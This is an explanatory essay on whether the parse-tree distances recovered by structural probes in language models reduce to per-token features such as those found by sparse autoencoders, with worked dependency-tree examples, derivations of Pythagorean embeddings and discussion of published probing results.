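# Whether the Tree Distances Found in Language Models Reduce to Features of Single Tokens

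## Parse trees, structural probes and sparse dictionaries

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. It represents each word of a sentence as a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and interpretability researchers study these vectors to find out what information they contain. Some early work looked for grammar. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) studied networks that had never been taught grammar. For each network, they found a linear map of its vectors, which they called a structural probe, under which the squared distance between two words roughly equals the number of steps between them in the sentence's parse tree.

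Sparse autoencoders describe the same vectors in a second way, breaking each word's vector into a short list of features. The two descriptions do not obviously agree, because a distance belongs to a pair of words and the geometry might hold information about pairs that no list of single-word features could supply. Algebra can settle part of this question, and the rest needs experiments.

### Dependency trees

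A dependency tree records which words of a sentence depend on which others. Every word except the root, which is usually the main verb, depends on exactly one other word, its head. In "the dog chased the cat", the root is "chased". "Dog" and "cat" depend on it as its subject and object, and each "the" depends on its own noun. The tree has five words and four edges.

The depth of a word is the number of edges between it and the root. "Chased" has depth 0, "dog" and "cat" have depth 1, and each "the" has depth 2. The tree distance between two words is the number of edges on the path that joins them. To get from the first "the" to the second, one climbs to "dog" and then to "chased", and comes down through "cat", which makes four edges. The full set of distances is:

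| | the (first) | dog | chased | the (second) | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the (first) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| chased | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| the (second) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| cat | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The four pairs at distance 1 are the four edges of the tree. The table is therefore enough to redraw the tree, except for the direction of the edges. Depth gives the direction, since the deeper end of an edge is always the dependent. Tree distance also differs from distance along the sentence. "Chased" and the second "the" are adjacent in the sentence but two edges apart in the tree, while "dog" and "cat" are three places apart in the sentence but also only two edges apart.

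A network that predicts text has a reason to keep track of sentence structure. Stanford NLP Group's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an explainer Hewitt wrote to accompany the paper, uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". The sentence contains the string "the store was out of food", but the chef is the one out of food, and a good guess at the next sentence depends on knowing that. In the parse tree, "chef" is closer to "was" than "store" is.

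These trees come from annotators, who follow conventions. Hewitt and Manning used the Penn Treebank, a corpus of parsed *Wall Street Journal* text, with the Stanford Dependencies scheme. Much later work uses Universal Dependencies instead. Linguists disagree about some heads, such as whether a preposition governs its noun or the reverse. Hewitt and Manning gave this as one reason to probe for distances instead of heads, because a representation can differ from the annotations on such points and still have roughly the same overall shape.

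### Vectors that depend on context

Early word embeddings, such as word2vec and GloVe, assign one vector to each vocabulary entry. The running example shows why no linear map could recover a tree from them. Both occurrences of "the" would have the same vector, so their difference would be zero, and every linear map sends zero to zero. The predicted distance between them would therefore be 0, but it is 4 in the table. The two would also be equally far from "dog", but their distances from it in the table are 1 and 3.

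Contextual vectors avoid this because they depend on the whole text, so each occurrence of a word gets its own vector. Hewitt and Manning studied two networks that produce them. ELMo is a recurrent network, which processes a sentence word by word. BERT is a transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in which a mechanism called attention lets the vector at one word draw on the vectors at others. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, describe a transformer as having one running vector per token, which every module takes as input and adds to. A token is the model's unit of text. It may be a fragment of a word, in which case researchers usually average the fragments' vectors, and for most purposes one token can stand for one word. A token's activation at a layer is the value of its running vector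 after that layer.

BERT computes each word's vector from the words on both sides. In a left-to-right model such as GPT-2, a vector depends only on its own word and the words before it, so an opening "the" has the same vector in every sentence, whatever its depth in the parse tree.

### The structural probe

Write $h_i$ for the activation of word $i$, a vector of $m$ numbers. The probe is a matrix $B$ with $k$ rows and $m$ columns, and it predicts the distance between words $i$ and $j$ as

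$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)^{T}\big(B(h_i-h_j)\big) = \lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2 .$$

The probe subtracts one vector from the other, multiplies the difference by $B$, and adds up the squares of the resulting $k$ numbers. Here $k$ is the dimension of the space $B$ maps into, and the probe rank in that sense. A network has to store many things besides syntax, and $B$ can discard the directions that hold them.

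Hewitt and Manning fit $B$ by gradient descent on parsed sentences. With $d_T$ for the true tree distance and $|s_\ell|$ for the number of words in sentence $\ell$, they minimise

$$\min_B \sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{|s_\ell|^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big|\, d_T(w_i^\ell,w_j^\ell) - d_B(h_i^\ell,h_j^\ell)^2 \Big| .$$

A predicted value of 1.4 for "chased" and "cat", whose true distance is 1, adds 0.4 to the inner sum. Dividing by $|s_\ell|^2$ keeps long sentences from dominating the loss, since a five-word sentence has 25 ordered pairs and a twenty-word sentence has 400. The probe uses the same $B$ for every sentence and has no parameters for particular words or trees. The language model stays frozen.

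Hewitt and Manning found that matching the tree distance with the squared vector distance, as in the formula, worked consistently better than matching it with the unsquared distance. They admitted that this was awkward, since a squared distance need not obey the triangle inequality, and they left the reason to future work. After training, both distances give the same tree, because squaring does not change the order of the distances.

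A second probe, trained separately, has the same form but takes one vector at a time. It uses a different matrix $B$, such that $\lVert B h_i\rVert^2$ approximates the depth of word $i$. Together the two probes give a directed tree, in which the distances determine the edges and the depths determine their directions.

### From distances to a tree, and how to score it

The predicted distances are not whole numbers, so one cannot find the tree's edges by looking for pairs at distance 1. The standard method is to build the minimum spanning tree, the set of edges that connects all the words with the smallest total length. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) uses Kruskal's algorithm, which goes through the pairs from closest to furthest and accepts each one unless it would close a loop.

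Suppose a probe gives these invented distances: 0.8 for the second "the" and "cat", 0.9 for the first "the" and "dog", 1.2 for "dog" and "chased", 1.3 for "chased" and the second "the", and 1.4 for "chased" and "cat". Every other pair is above 2 and in the right order. The algorithm accepts the first four pairs as edges. It then rejects "chased" and "cat" because they are already connected through the second "the". The resulting tree has one wrong edge, between "chased" and the second "the".

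The undirected unlabelled attachment score, or UUAS, is the share of true edges that the spanning tree recovers, ignoring punctuation and the edges' direction and grammatical label. In the example it is three out of four, or 75%. The distance correlation (DSpr. in the papers) uses the whole table. It is a Spearman correlation between the predicted and true distances, so it compares their order. Hewitt and Manning compute it for each word's distances to the rest of its sentence, average over sentences of the same length, and then average over lengths from 5 to 50. Ranking all ten pairs of the example together, which is simpler, gives a correlation of 0.91. Correcting the misplaced pair would raise it to 0.95. It cannot reach 1 because several true distances are tied while the predicted ones are not.

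So one error among the closest pairs lowers the UUAS by a quarter but barely changes the correlation. A probe can also get neighbours right and misjudge words that are far apart, which lowers the correlation more than the UUAS. Both scores depend only on the order of the distances, although the training loss penalises errors in their size. A high score therefore does not show that the squared distances equal 1, 2, 3 and 4.

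UUAS also averages over very different grammatical relations. When Vigneaux and colleagues measured each relation separately, links with a small closed set of words, such as the auxiliary of a passive verb, scored near the top. The link between a main verb and the verb of an adverbial clause ("the cookies burned because I forgot them") scored near the bottom.

### The results of 2019

Hewitt and Manning trained a probe on each layer of each network and tested it on held-out Penn Treebank sentences. The scores below are from their best layers. "Root found" is the share of sentences in which the depth probe assigns the smallest depth to the true root, and "depth correlation" is the Spearman correlation for depth.

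| Network and layer | UUAS (%) | Distance correlation | Root found (%) | Depth correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 | 0.87 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 | 0.89 |

Untrained and context-free baselines scored lower, and a map into a few dozen dimensions did about as well as a full-sized one. Hewitt and Manning concluded that the vector geometry of these networks implicitly embeds entire syntax trees.

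Their reviewers objected that one could simply train a probe to predict each word's head, as an ordinary parser does. The reply was that the structural probe tests a much stricter claim, that the distance between every pair of words matches their distance in the parse tree and that this is a property of the space as a whole. On this view the vectors encode more than which word governs which. This is a strong reading of the result, because the distances follow entirely from the list of heads. A network that stored only the heads would already have stored, in some form, everything that the distances contain. It might still fail the test if a linear map and a squared distance could not recover the distances from that form.

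Structural probes are now routinely used on large language models. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, trained 64-dimensional probes on 13 models of 1 to 27 billion parameters from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen families. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, trained 256-dimensional probes on 32 models of up to 8 billion parameters. Chen and Chin report peak UUAS between 0.56 and 0.67 and distance correlations between 0.65 and 0.76. These figures are not evidence of a decline since BERT, because the text is web English instead of newspaper English, the annotation scheme is different, and the models run left to right, so each vector is computed without the words that follow it.

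### Sparse autoencoders

The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, starts from a different idea of what an activation is. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents far more features than it has dimensions, by giving them overlapping directions in the same space. A single coordinate of the vector then means little by itself. An SAE is a small second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the notation of He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, it computes for an activation $x$

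$$f(x)=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x)+b_{\text{dec}},$$

and training minimises $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert f(x)\rVert_1$. Here $\sigma$ is a function that sets negative values to zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary, and each entry of $f(x)$ is the strength with which one of them is present on this token. An entry of the dictionary, together with its activation, is a latent. The first term of the loss rewards an accurate copy. The second penalises the total activation of the latents, so that most of them stay at zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

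Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) describes a dictionary that decomposes a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. For the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, He and colleagues train dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 entries. They replace the second term of the loss with a direct count of the active latents and aim for an average of 80 or 160 per token. Many latents have a meaning that people can recognise, but, as *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) acknowledges, researchers still disagree about how well such dictionaries capture what a network represents.

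For the word "dog" in the running example, an ideal SAE might return a list such as "noun", "animal", "subject of a verb" and "second word of the sentence", each with a strength. These labels are invented; in practice a researcher has to guess them from the texts on which a latent is active. SAEs therefore suit the view that an activation is a list of features. Each list belongs to one token. SAEs for language models train on individual token-level activations, as *Latent Terms* (2026) notes, and no term in the loss compares one token with another. A latent may still carry information about another word, because attention has already mixed the context into the token's vector.

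The structural probe is more similar to this than it first appears. It predicts the distance between two words, but its only inputs are two vectors, one for each word, so whatever it finds must already be present in some form in the separate vectors. In the running example, "dog" is one edge from the first "the" and three edges from the second. Both instances of "the" are at the same depth, so the vectors must hold something more than word and depth to tell the pairs apart. Even if a linear map can read tree distance from activations, it remains unclear whether that extra information is one more feature on each word's list or an arrangement of the vectors that no list of single-token features describes.

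## How a squared distance is built from one vector per token

### Two norms and an inner product

Write $x_i = Bh_i$ for the point to which the probe sends word $i$. Multiplying out the squared distance between two points gives

$$\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2=\lVert x_i\rVert^2+\lVert x_j\rVert^2-2\,x_i\cdot x_j .$$

The first two terms are squared norms, and each depends on one word alone. Only the inner product depends on both words. It multiplies their lists of $k$ numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. For given norms, a larger inner product means a smaller distance. A probe $B$ defines an inner product $h_i^{T}Ah_j$ on the network's original space, with $A=B^{T}B$. Hewitt and Manning hypothesize that for some $A$ the squared distances follow the parse tree.

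Tree distance splits up in a similar way. The path from word $i$ to word $j$ climbs to their lowest common ancestor, the deepest word that lies at or above both, and then comes down. Each word counts as lying at or above itself. If $c$ is that ancestor, the climb takes $\text{depth}(i)-\text{depth}(c)$ edges and the descent takes $\text{depth}(j)-\text{depth}(c)$, so

$$d_T(i,j)=\text{depth}(i)+\text{depth}(j)-2\,\text{depth}(c).$$

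In "the dog chased the cat", the first "the" has depth 2 and "dog" has depth 1. Their lowest common ancestor is "dog", so their distance is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1. For "dog" and the second "the", the depths are also 1 and 2, but the lowest common ancestor is "chased", at depth 0, so their distance is 1 + 2 − 0 = 3.

When a probe fits a sentence perfectly, every squared distance equals the tree distance, and the two formulas correspond term by term. Shifting all the points together to put the root at the origin changes no distance. Each word's squared norm is then its squared distance from the root, which is its depth, so the inner product of two words must be the depth of their lowest common ancestor. That depth is also the number of ancestors the two words share, leaving out the root and counting each word as its own ancestor. The first "the" shares one ancestor with "dog", namely "dog" itself, and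 the second "the" shares none. Since both instances of "the" have the same depth, the difference between their distances from "dog", 1 and 3, comes entirely from the inner product.

Real probes do not put the root at the origin. Shifting all of a sentence's vectors together leaves the distances between them unchanged, so the norms under a distance probe need not be depths, and Hewitt and Manning train a second matrix for depth. *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (2020) proposed the orthogonal structural probe, and *Examining Cross-lingual Contextual Embeddings with Orthogonal Structural Probes* (2021) applied it across languages. This probe factors $B$ into a rotation and a list of weights on the rotated axes. The distance and depth probes can share the rotation, but each learns its own weights. On a tree of word meanings, where specific terms sit below general ones,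 sharing the rotation lowered the depth correlation only from 0.88 to 0.87.

### Why the distance has to be squared

Hewitt and Manning left open why squared distances fit better than plain ones. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) gave a mathematical reason in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*: most trees do not fit into Euclidean space if their distances stay unsquared.

The running example is an exception because its words form a chain if edge direction is ignored, the–dog–chased–cat–the, and a chain fits on a straight line with one unit between neighbours. Adding one word breaks this. In "the dog chased the cat yesterday", "chased" has three dependents, "dog", "cat" and "yesterday", which must each lie 1 away from "chased" and 2 away from each other. Two steps of length 1 cover a distance of 2 only in a straight line, so "chased" must be the midpoint between "dog" and "cat",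 and also between "dog" and "yesterday". "Cat" and "yesterday" then occupy the same point, although they should be 2 apart.

Squared distances can match the tree distances among "chased" and its three dependents. If "chased" is at the origin and its dependents are at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), each dependent is at distance 1 from "chased", and the squared distance between any two dependents is 1 + 1 = 2.

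Coenen and colleagues also considered requiring the distance raised to some power $p$, between 1 and 2, to equal the tree distance. If a head with $r$ dependents is placed at the origin, its dependents are then $r$ vectors of length 1. Some pair of them has an inner product of at least $-1/(r-1)$ and so lies at most $\sqrt{2+2/(r-1)}$ apart. With $p=1.5$ and five dependents, this distance raised to the power $p$ is at most 1.99, just short of the tree distance of 2 between two dependents. For any $p$ below 2, enough dependents make the fit impossible, so 2 is the smallest exponent that works for every tree. Larger exponents work too, because a theorem Schoenberg published in 1937 implies that distances that fit with one exponent also fit with any larger one.

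This explains why plain distance does badly, but it does not show that 2 is the best exponent for English sentences. The same argument rules out an exponent of 1.9 only when a head has at least 28 dependents, though other tree shapes may rule it out sooner. Hewitt and Manning guessed that squaring might work better because of the gradients of the training loss, which is also compatible with the theorem.

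### One perpendicular step per edge

Coenen and colleagues call an arrangement in which squared distance equals tree distance a Pythagorean embedding. They prove that every tree with $n$ nodes has one in $n-1$ dimensions, and the proof is a construction. A tree with $n$ words has $n-1$ edges, so give each edge an axis of its own. Put the root at the origin, and put every other word one unit from its head along the axis of the edge that joins them:

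$$f(\text{root})=0,\qquad f(i)=f(\text{head}(i))+e_i .$$

Here $e_i$ is the unit vector for the edge above word $i$. Applying the rule repeatedly up to the root gives $f(i)$ as the sum of $e_a$ over all words $a$ at or above $i$, except the root. In $f(i) - f(j)$, the vectors for words at or above both $i$ and $j$ cancel. This leaves one vector for each edge on the path from $i$ to $j$, with a plus sign on $i$'s side of the lowest common ancestor and a minus sign on $j$'s side. These vectors are perpendicular and each has length 1, so by Pythagoras the squared length of $f(i) - f(j)$ is the number of edges on the path, which is the tree distance.

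Biologists already had this result for evolutionary trees. Layer and Rhodes (2016), in *Phylogenetic trees and Euclidean embeddings*, gave a direct proof of an observation from 2011 whose original justification had a gap. Their proof allows edges of different lengths, with a step of $\sqrt{w}$ for an edge of length $w$. They also prove that the arrangement is unique up to rotation, reflection and shift, and that the points for any $n$ nodes span exactly $n-1$ dimensions, which matters when a probe has fewer dimensions than a sentence has words.

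Uniqueness matters to whether the geometry holds information about pairs that can't be reduced to single tokens. If a probe fitted a sentence exactly, its points would have to form the shape that the construction produces, because any arrangement with the same distances has the same shape, however it was built.

Layer and Rhodes derive further properties of an exact fit. If the paths connecting the words within one group share no edge with the paths connecting the words within another, the two groups span perpendicular spaces. In the running example, the step from "dog" to the first "the" is perpendicular to the step from "cat" to the second "the". In an exact fit, no three points form an obtuse angle. This resolves the difficulty Hewitt and Manning raised about the triangle inequality, because squared distances violate that inequality exactly when three points form an obtuse angle. If a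 trained probe's points do form one, its predictions are not the distances of any tree.

### Tree distance as a count of differing features

In the construction, each word's coordinates are zeros and ones. For the running example, with one column for each word other than the root, they are:

| | dog | cat | the (first) | the (second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the (first) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| dog | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
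| chased | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the (second) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| cat | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An entry is 1 if the word at the top of the column lies at or above the word in the row in the tree. Each entry is an ancestor feature, which a single token's vector could encode. The tree distance between two words is the number of columns in which their rows differ. The two instances of "the" differ in all four columns and are four edges apart, while "dog" and "cat" differ in two. The number of ones in a row is the word's depth, and the inner product of two rows is the number of columns in which both have a one. A column for "chased", the root, would contain only ones because the root lies at or above every word, so it would add nothing to any distance.

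*Kernel of Partition Paths* (2026) uses the same construction for decision trees, which classify an input through a series of branching questions. Each node has a coordinate that records whether the input falls in that node's region, scaled for the length of the edge. The squared distance between two inputs then equals their path distance in the tree. The nodes of a decision tree are regions of the data, so a coordinate describes one input without referring to any other. In a sentence's tree the nodes are words, so a coordinate can describe how one word relates to another.

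The distances stay the same whichever word is taken as the root. If "dog" is the root of the running example, every entry in the "dog" column flips, and a one in that column now marks the words outside the phrase "the dog". Layer and Rhodes prove in general that a different base node only shifts and reflects the points. An axis therefore divides the sentence into two groups, but the distances do not determine which group is lower in the tree. This is why distances give undirected edges. The polar probe, which Diego-Simón and colleagues apply to large language models, extends the structural probe to recover each edge's direction and grammatical type.

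Good recovery of the edges does not require complete ancestor lists either. In *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) point out that the spanning tree would still be right if a network placed each word near its head and far from all other words, with no further gradation. They trained the same distance function on the final layer of multilingual BERT, once with Hewitt and Manning's loss (the structural probe) and once with a standard parser's loss, which rewards only correct trees. The parser recovered more edges in seven of nine languages, by 11.1 points in English, but the structural probe had the better distance correlation in all nine.

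Two matrices $B$ of the same form, fitted to the same vectors, can emphasise different parts of the geometry. The distance correlation is the closer of the two scores to a test of what the ancestor lists imply, that distances should be right even between words far apart in the tree.

### How far real embeddings depart from the ideal

Measured distances depart systematically from an exact embedding. Coenen and colleagues applied Hewitt and Manning's probe to layer 16 of BERT-large and averaged the squared edge lengths for each grammatical relation. In an exact embedding, every average would be 1. The averages ranged from about 1.2, for verb particles and adverbial clauses, to 2.5, for relations such as the auxiliary of a passive verb. They suggest that BERT's representation of syntax has a quantitative aspect that ordinary dependency grammar lacks.

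Chen and Chin found that the probe distance can depart from the annotated distance depending on the surrounding construction. They compared English sentences in which a question word has moved out of an embedded clause, as in "who did she say left?", and measured the probe distance between the embedded subject and its verb. The annotated distance between these two words is the same in all the sentences. But in all 13 models, at a majority of layers, the probe distance was shorter than the baseline when the embedded clause was finite and longer when it was infinitival.

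Unequal edge lengths are not by themselves evidence against ancestor features. In Layer and Rhodes's version, an edge of length $w$ becomes a feature of strength $\sqrt{w}$, so a relation with an average length of 2.5 corresponds to a feature of strength about 1.6, where the ideal is 1. Chen and Chin's result is harder to explain this way, because the strength would have to depend on the type of clause as well as on the relation. Clause type could still be a fact about a single token, but a list of ancestors doesn't include it, so a reduction to single-token features would have to add it.

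### Random branches

The axes don't have to be exactly perpendicular. In Coenen and colleagues' random branch embedding, each edge gets a random vector. Two random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so the squared distances between words approximately match their distances in the tree. Each word's position is its head's position plus one new random vector.

One can derive the size of the error. Let every edge have an independent vector $v$ in $k$ dimensions, whose entries are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $1/k$, so that its squared length is 1 on average. The difference between two words $m$ edges apart is a sum of $m$ such vectors with plus or minus signs. Each entry of the sum is Gaussian with variance $m/k$. The squared length is therefore $m/k$ times the sum of the squares of $k$ independent standard Gaussian numbers. Such a sum has mean $k$ and variance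 $2k$, which gives

$$\text{mean}=\frac{m}{k}\,k=m,\qquad \text{standard deviation}=\frac{m}{k}\sqrt{2k}=m\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}} .$$

Theorem 3 of *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* gives the same mean but a standard deviation of $\sqrt{m/2k}$, and the revised version of October 2019 keeps this formula. The paper's proof reaches the same Gaussian distribution as the derivation above, but the formula does not follow from it. For example, with one edge and one dimension, the squared length is the square of a standard Gaussian variable, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The formula gives 0.71. In general, it understates the standard deviation by a factor of $2\sqrt{m}$.

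| Tree distance | Standard deviation, 64 dimensions | Standard deviation, 1,024 dimensions | Printed formula, 64 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 1.77 | 0.44 | 0.28 |

With the correct formula, the error in the random version is a constant fraction of the distance, about 18% in 64 dimensions, whereas the printed formula implies that the error shrinks relative to the distance as distances grow. Pairs at distances 1 and 2 would then rarely be ranked in the wrong order, but pairs at distances 9 and 10 often would. Part of the error comes from the varying lengths of the random vectors. If every branch has length exactly 1, a single edge has no error, and the standard deviation for longer paths falls slightly, to $\sqrt{2m(m-1)/k}$. The remaining error comes from small overlaps between branches that are not quite perpendicular.

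Coenen and colleagues projected BERT's points for a short sentence into two dimensions and compared them by eye with projections of an exact tree embedding, a random branch embedding and a set of random points. They saw a clear resemblance between BERT and the two tree embeddings. But the arrangement needs a dimension for every edge, and a two-dimensional projection discards most of it, so this comparison by eye cannot show whether BERT is closer to the exact embedding or the random branch embedding.

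The random version also shows a limit of the uniqueness theorem, which determines the embedding of a sentence's tree only up to rotation. The rotation may differ between sentences, so a single probe $B$ could recover distances in every sentence even though the direction that marks "below the subject" in one sentence marks something else in another. Within one sentence, ancestor features can always be read from an exact embedding, but only trivially. The $n$ points span $n-1$ dimensions, so a suitable linear function can assign any values to the words, including meaningless ones. For ancestor features to be among the network's own features, the code that identifies ancestors would have to stay the same across sentences, and a good distance correlation does not establish that. If the branch directions were effectively new in each sentence, a sparse autoencoder with a fixed dictionary would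 have no entries for them.

### Three meanings of "relational"

Whether tree distance is "relational" information depends on the meaning of the word, and there are at least three.

In a transformer, attention weights are the clear example of information stored for a pair of tokens. Each attention head, one of several parallel units in a layer, computes a weight for every ordered pair, which sets how much the vector at one token draws on the vector at the other. Coenen and colleagues tested whether these weights reveal grammar. For each pair of words in a Penn Treebank sentence, they collected the weights from all heads and layers of BERT-base, 144 in all, and trained linear classifiers on them. One classifier predicted whether a dependency existed between the two words and was right 85.8% of the time on a balanced set of pairs. Another predicted which of 30 types a known dependency belonged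 to and was right 71.9% of the time. The most common type made up about 12% of the test examples.

The attention weights therefore carry a good deal of syntactic information in a simple form, though the 85.8% accuracy is less impressive than it looks. A 20-word sentence has 190 pairs of words and only 19 edges. If the classifier made errors at the same rate on both kinds of pair, it would accept about 16 true edges and 24 false ones. Performance also varied widely between types of link, with the classifier identifying 95% of those between determiners and their nouns but only 8% of those between a verb and an adverbial clause. Coenen and colleagues did not compare these results with those of a classifier given only the positions of the words, which would also beat chance because many words stand next to their heads.

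A token's vector can also store information that points to another token. For example, the vector for "dog" alone could store the fact that its head is "chased", even though that fact refers to another word in the sentence. Ancestor features are pointing features in this sense.

A third kind of information is stored on one token and describes only that token. Examples of these self-contained features are that the word is a noun, that it is second in the sentence, or that it has depth 1. Depth is a borderline case because it depends on the whole tree. But two words with different heads can have the same depth, and knowing a word's depth does not identify any other word.

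The structural probe cannot detect information that exists only for pairs. Its prediction is

$$\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2=\sum_{r=1}^{k}\big(b_r\cdot h_i-b_r\cdot h_j\big)^2,$$

where $b_r$ is the $r$-th row of $B$. Each $b_r\cdot h_i$ is a number that one can compute from the vector of word $i$ with every other word hidden. If two pairs of words had the same vectors but different attention weights, the probe would assign them the same distance. Syntactic information in the attention weights can affect the result only after attention has used it to change the vectors.

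It follows algebraically that the distances a structural probe finds always reduce to per-token readings, for any network and any $B$. This is compatible with Hewitt and Manning's description of the result as a global property of the space, because a rule that applies to all pairs can still take its inputs from one word at a time. The content of those readings remains in dispute. If they are ancestor features, each vector contains information about particular other words. If they are depth, position and word class, the network may reproduce much of the tree's geometry without recording which word belongs to which. The inner products, which count the ancestors two words share, are the place to look for the difference. Depth, position and word class can supply the norms in full, since the norms are depths, but they have no obvious way to supply the inner products, except to the extent that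 words with similar depth, position and word class also tend to share ancestors.

### The angles between features

Even a complete list of each token's features would not fix the distances. Suppose that every point is a sum of feature directions, $x_i=\sum_f a_{if}\,u_f$, where $a_{if}$ is the strength of feature $f$ on word $i$ and $u_f$ is the direction of that feature after the probe has acted on it. Then

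$$\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2=\sum_f\sum_g (a_{if}-a_{jf})(a_{ig}-a_{jg})\;u_f\cdot u_g .$$

The strengths come from the two lists, but the inner products $u_f\cdot u_g$ depend instead on the lengths of the feature directions and the angles between them. The directions must be perpendicular and of length 1 for the sum to reduce to the number of entries in which the lists differ.

The probe can predict different distances from the same table of zeros and ones if the angles between the feature directions change. In the running example, if the directions for "dog lies at or above this word" and "cat lies at or above this word" have a cosine of 0.5, the squared distance between "dog" and "cat" is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which makes them look like neighbours in the tree. The squared distance between the two instances of "the" falls from 4 to 3.

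A version of this problem affects sparse autoencoders in general. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024) argues that even if an autoencoder rebuilt every activation perfectly and researchers could describe every latent exactly, the positions of the feature directions would still need explaining. If directions overlap only because space is limited, as the superposition hypothesis holds, the particular overlaps should mean little. But the directions for the days of the week lie on a circle in the right order, and maps of large dictionaries show related features close together. A complete table of the directions would reproduce this geometry, but Apollo Research argues that nobody understands such a table well enough for it to count as an explanation.

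The objection is weaker for parse trees than for the days of the week. The angles between features are the same in every sentence, so they add no information about particular pairs of words. Ancestor features also require only that all their directions be perpendicular to each other, which is nearly true of random directions in a high-dimensional space. Self-contained features would need a more particular pattern of angles to imitate a tree, and that pattern would itself need explaining. In both cases, the angles that matter are those after multiplication by $B$. The probe can stretch some directions and remove others, so two latents that are perpendicular in the dictionary may not be perpendicular in the space where the distances are measured.

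## Whether depth, position and word identity explain the distances

The simplest explanation of the distances would be that each word's vector encodes the word's depth in the tree, its position in the sentence and its identity, but nothing about any other particular word. These features don't fully determine the distances, because two trees can agree on all of them and still have different distances. They could still give nearly the right distances in practice, since English trees are shallow and most of their edges connect nearby words.

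### A sentence with two trees

"Give students only books" has two readings. If "only" modifies "students", nobody else gets books. If it modifies "books", the students get nothing else.

| | "only" modifies "students" | "only" modifies "books" |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of the four words | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Depths of the four words | 0, 1, 2, 1 | 0, 1, 2, 1 |
| Distance from "only" to "students" | 1 | 3 |
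| Distance from "only" to "books" | 3 | 1 |

The other four distances are the same in both trees. Any rule that maps a word's identity, position and depth to a point in space gives the same four points for both trees, so it predicts the same distances for both. It can therefore be right about each of the two differing distances in at most one tree. This holds however many dimensions the space has and whether or not the rule is linear. Adding the grammatical role doesn't help, because "only" is a modifier in both trees and the other words keep their roles too. The trees differ in which word "only" depends on, and that is a fact about another word.

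The example concerns trees and can't be tested by giving a network the sentence alone. The network computes the same vectors for the same four words, so a structural probe gives the same answer for both readings. The vectors can differ only if something else differs, such as an earlier sentence that makes one reading the natural one ("Staff can have laptops too").

The failure has little effect on the usual scores. A predictor that always attaches "only" to "books" recovers all three edges of one tree and two of the three in the other. If the two readings were equally common, its UUAS would average 83%.

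### How much depth and position determine

Depth alone narrows the possible distances a good deal. The distance between two words is the sum of their depths minus twice the depth of their lowest common ancestor, so their depths determine whether it is odd or even and its smallest and largest possible values. Two words directly below the root are always 2 apart. Words at depths 1 and 2, like "students" and "only", are either 1 or 3 apart. The range widens further down the tree, so two words at depth 6 can be 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 or 12 apart.

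Most trees do not go much deeper than that. *Easy-First Dependency Parsing with Hierarchical Tree LSTMs* (2016) reports that 49% of the trees in the Penn Treebank's training set have a height of at most 6, and 94% a height of at most 10. In the same set, 93% of the trees contain at least one word with four or more dependents. A 25-word tree of height 6 has an average of about four words per level, so a word's depth is rarely enough to identify it.

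The simplest way to turn depths into distances is to assume that no two words share an ancestor below the root. Each position in the sentence gets its own axis, and each word sits at the square root of its depth along that axis, so the squared distance between two words is the sum of their depths. For "the dog chased the cat", this is right for eight of the ten pairs. The exceptions are each "the" and its own noun, where it gives 3 instead of 1. The distance correlation over the ten pairs is 0.56. The spanning tree is worse because it attaches every word directly to the root, so it finds only the edges that touch the root, which here are two of the four.

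Word order can supply most of the missing information. In most English sentences, the edges of the tree do not cross when drawn above the words. All the words between a word and its head then lie below that head in the tree, so they are deeper than the head. The head must therefore be the nearest shallower word on the left or right, exactly one level up, which leaves at most two candidates.

In "the dog chased the cat", the second "the" has depth 2. Its head must be "cat", because the nearest shallower word on its left, "chased", is two levels up. The same reasoning works for every other word, so depths and positions determine the whole tree. In "Give students only books", they determine everything except the head of "only", which could be "students" on its left or "books" on its right, since both have depth 1.

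When depth and position fit more than one tree, word identity often determines which is correct. "Give students some books" and "Give students abroad books" have the same depths in the same positions, but "some" attaches to the noun after it, while "abroad" here attaches to the noun before it. A table listing the direction in which each word usually attaches would give the right tree for both.

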